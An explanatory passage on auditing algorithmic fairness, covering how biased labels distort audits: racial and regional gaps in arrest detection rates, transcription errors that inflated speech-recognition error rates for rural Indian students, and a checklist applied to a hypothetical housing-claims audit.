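Detection is easier to measure for violent crime, because the victim usually sees the offender. Earlier studies compared victims' descriptions of offenders in the US national survey with arrest records and found roughly the same racial mix in both. If Black people make up 40% of both the offenders victims describe and the people arrested, police must on average be arresting Black and white offenders at similar rates. Some criminologists concluded that arrests for violence are an almost unbiased measure of offending by race.

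Fogliato and colleagues, in their 2021 study of violent incidents in 16 states, showed that this average conceals large differences. They didn't use the victim survey. They used police records that describe the offender even when nobody has been arrested, and calculated the share of recorded incidents that led to an arrest:

| Offense | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Black rate divided by white rate |
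|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 0.92 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 0.93 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 0.53 |

For robbery, police arrested Black offenders only about half as often as white ones. These figures don't show that officers are lenient toward Black offenders, because differences between cities can produce such gaps. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, compared with 54% and 57% in the Nashville area. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Combining the two produces a gap of 15 percentage points because the places differ, much as the gap in Berkeley's admissions came from differences between departments.

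Someone who commits an assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested as someone who commits the same assault in Memphis. A risk score trained on arrests from both cities will therefore tend to understate the risk of people in Memphis. Adjusting the score by race alone would also change scores in Nashville, where there may be little to correct.

Police records also omit crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used the victim survey to estimate how likely victims are to report each kind of violent crime, given details such as injuries, weapons and whether they knew the offender. They then scaled up the police records to account for unreported crimes. For example, if victims report half of one kind of assault, an arrest rate of 40% among reported assaults becomes 20% among all such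 assaults.

Fogliato and colleagues estimated that police learn of about one violent crime in two and make an arrest for about one in five. Victims were slightly more likely to report crimes by Black offenders than crimes by white offenders, but crimes by Black offenders led to arrest less often. After the researchers adjusted for unreported crimes and the circumstances of each offense, the remaining racial differences in arrest were generally small.

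An auditor can't apply a detection ratio from one offense to another, because the racial gap in arrests for robbery runs in the opposite direction from the gap for drugs and drunk driving. The estimates can also be wrong because victims can misjudge an offender's race, some arrests are wrongful, and police record most Hispanic people as white. The victim survey is expensive, yet 18 years of it provided only 11,145 usable incidents with a single offender, too few to estimate detection in most cities. Zilka and colleagues faced this problem when they re-examined court risk scores. Their finding of a wider gap between Black and white people held under a range of assumptions about undetected offenses, but their results for Hispanic people varied so much that they doubted their data could support an estimate.

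### Cleaning the labels

Biased labels can also make a fair system look unfair. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to test whether speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked worse for rural Indians than for urban ones. They recorded 112 high school and college students who spoke English as a second language, and hired freelancers to write down what the students said. They then counted the differences between the software's transcript and the human one:

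word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) / words in the human transcript

When the researchers checked the recordings, they found that the freelancers had made many of the mistakes behind the software's seemingly much higher error rate with rural students. Rural students used more nonstandard grammar, and the freelancers, who lived in cities, had corrected it despite instructions not to.

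Suppose a student says "He go to market yesterday" and the software transcribes it exactly. If the freelancer transcribes it as "He went to the market yesterday", the software appears to have substituted one word and left out another. Its measured error rate is then two in six, or 33%, although its true error rate is zero. After Mishra and Gorana corrected the transcripts in two rounds, the gap between rural and urban students disappeared.

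Without this work, the researchers would have blamed the software for a bias in their own labels. A company that tried to close the apparent gap might have trained its software to rewrite what rural students said. The study was small and doesn't show that speech recognition is fair in general. An earlier American audit of five companies' software found an average error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

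Cleaning labels is slow and expensive, and nobody has set a standard for when they are clean enough. Reviewers can do it only if the original evidence still exists. They can listen to a recording again or reopen a benefit file, but they can't recheck a burglary that nobody reported.

Software can help decide which labels to recheck. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a way to find suspicious labels without a clean set for comparison. The labels are outlines that people drew around objects in images. In one dataset, the method estimated that 27% of the labels were wrong for one group and 14% for another. It works when errors affect only part of a group, because the correct labels show what the outline should look like. If annotators make the same mistake throughout a group, the mistake looks like a real feature of its images. The results are therefore a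 reason to inspect the labels, but they don't measure how many are wrong.

### Questions for an audit report

People who read an audit can rarely collect any of this evidence themselves, but they can check whether the auditor considered it:

1. Which baseline did the auditor use?
2. Who made the label, and why should it stand for the true outcome?
3. Who is missing from the data?
4. How precise is the result?
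5. How many people's group membership is unknown?
6. How large a difference in detection would overturn the conclusion?

Suppose the auditor of the housing system writes: "The system finds errors almost five times as often as random selection. It treats the groups more equally than caseworkers do, and its hit rate is 22% for both. We found no evidence of unfairness." In a footnote, the auditor mentions leaving out 300 claimants who didn't state their group, 60 of whom the system had flagged.

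Neither baseline supports the conclusion. The comparison with random selection pools the two groups, so it doesn't measure how the system treats each one. The caseworkers may share the system's bias, since the system learned from errors that staff and neighbors had noticed. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also want the auditor to report who chose this label and what alternatives they had considered. The data omits people whom earlier checks discouraged from claiming and counts every undiscovered error as a correct claim.

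The equal hit rates are also imprecise. They come from 200 flagged claims in group A and 50 in group B, so the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should test whether a disparity exceeds an acceptable limit, rather than whether it is exactly zero. If the city's limit were 5 points, the auditor would need about 530 flagged claims from each group to reduce the margin of error to that size.

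The 300 missing claimants matter less, because the system flags group A more often whichever groups they belong to. Depending on their groups, the true ratio of flags could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.1 instead of 4.0, and even 1.6 is outside the four-fifths range.

A modest difference in detection would overturn the finding on hit rates. If inspectors found 75% of the errors in group A's flagged claims and 60% of those in group B's, a ratio of 1.25, the true hit rates would be 29% for group A and 37% for group B, so the system would be flagging group A on weaker evidence. A detection ratio of 2 would also account for group A having twice as many recorded errors, a difference the city might cite to defend its flags.

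The auditor could therefore report that the system flags group A much more often, and that the records can't show whether group A makes more errors. To find out, the city could thoroughly check about 430 randomly chosen claims from each group. That would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.
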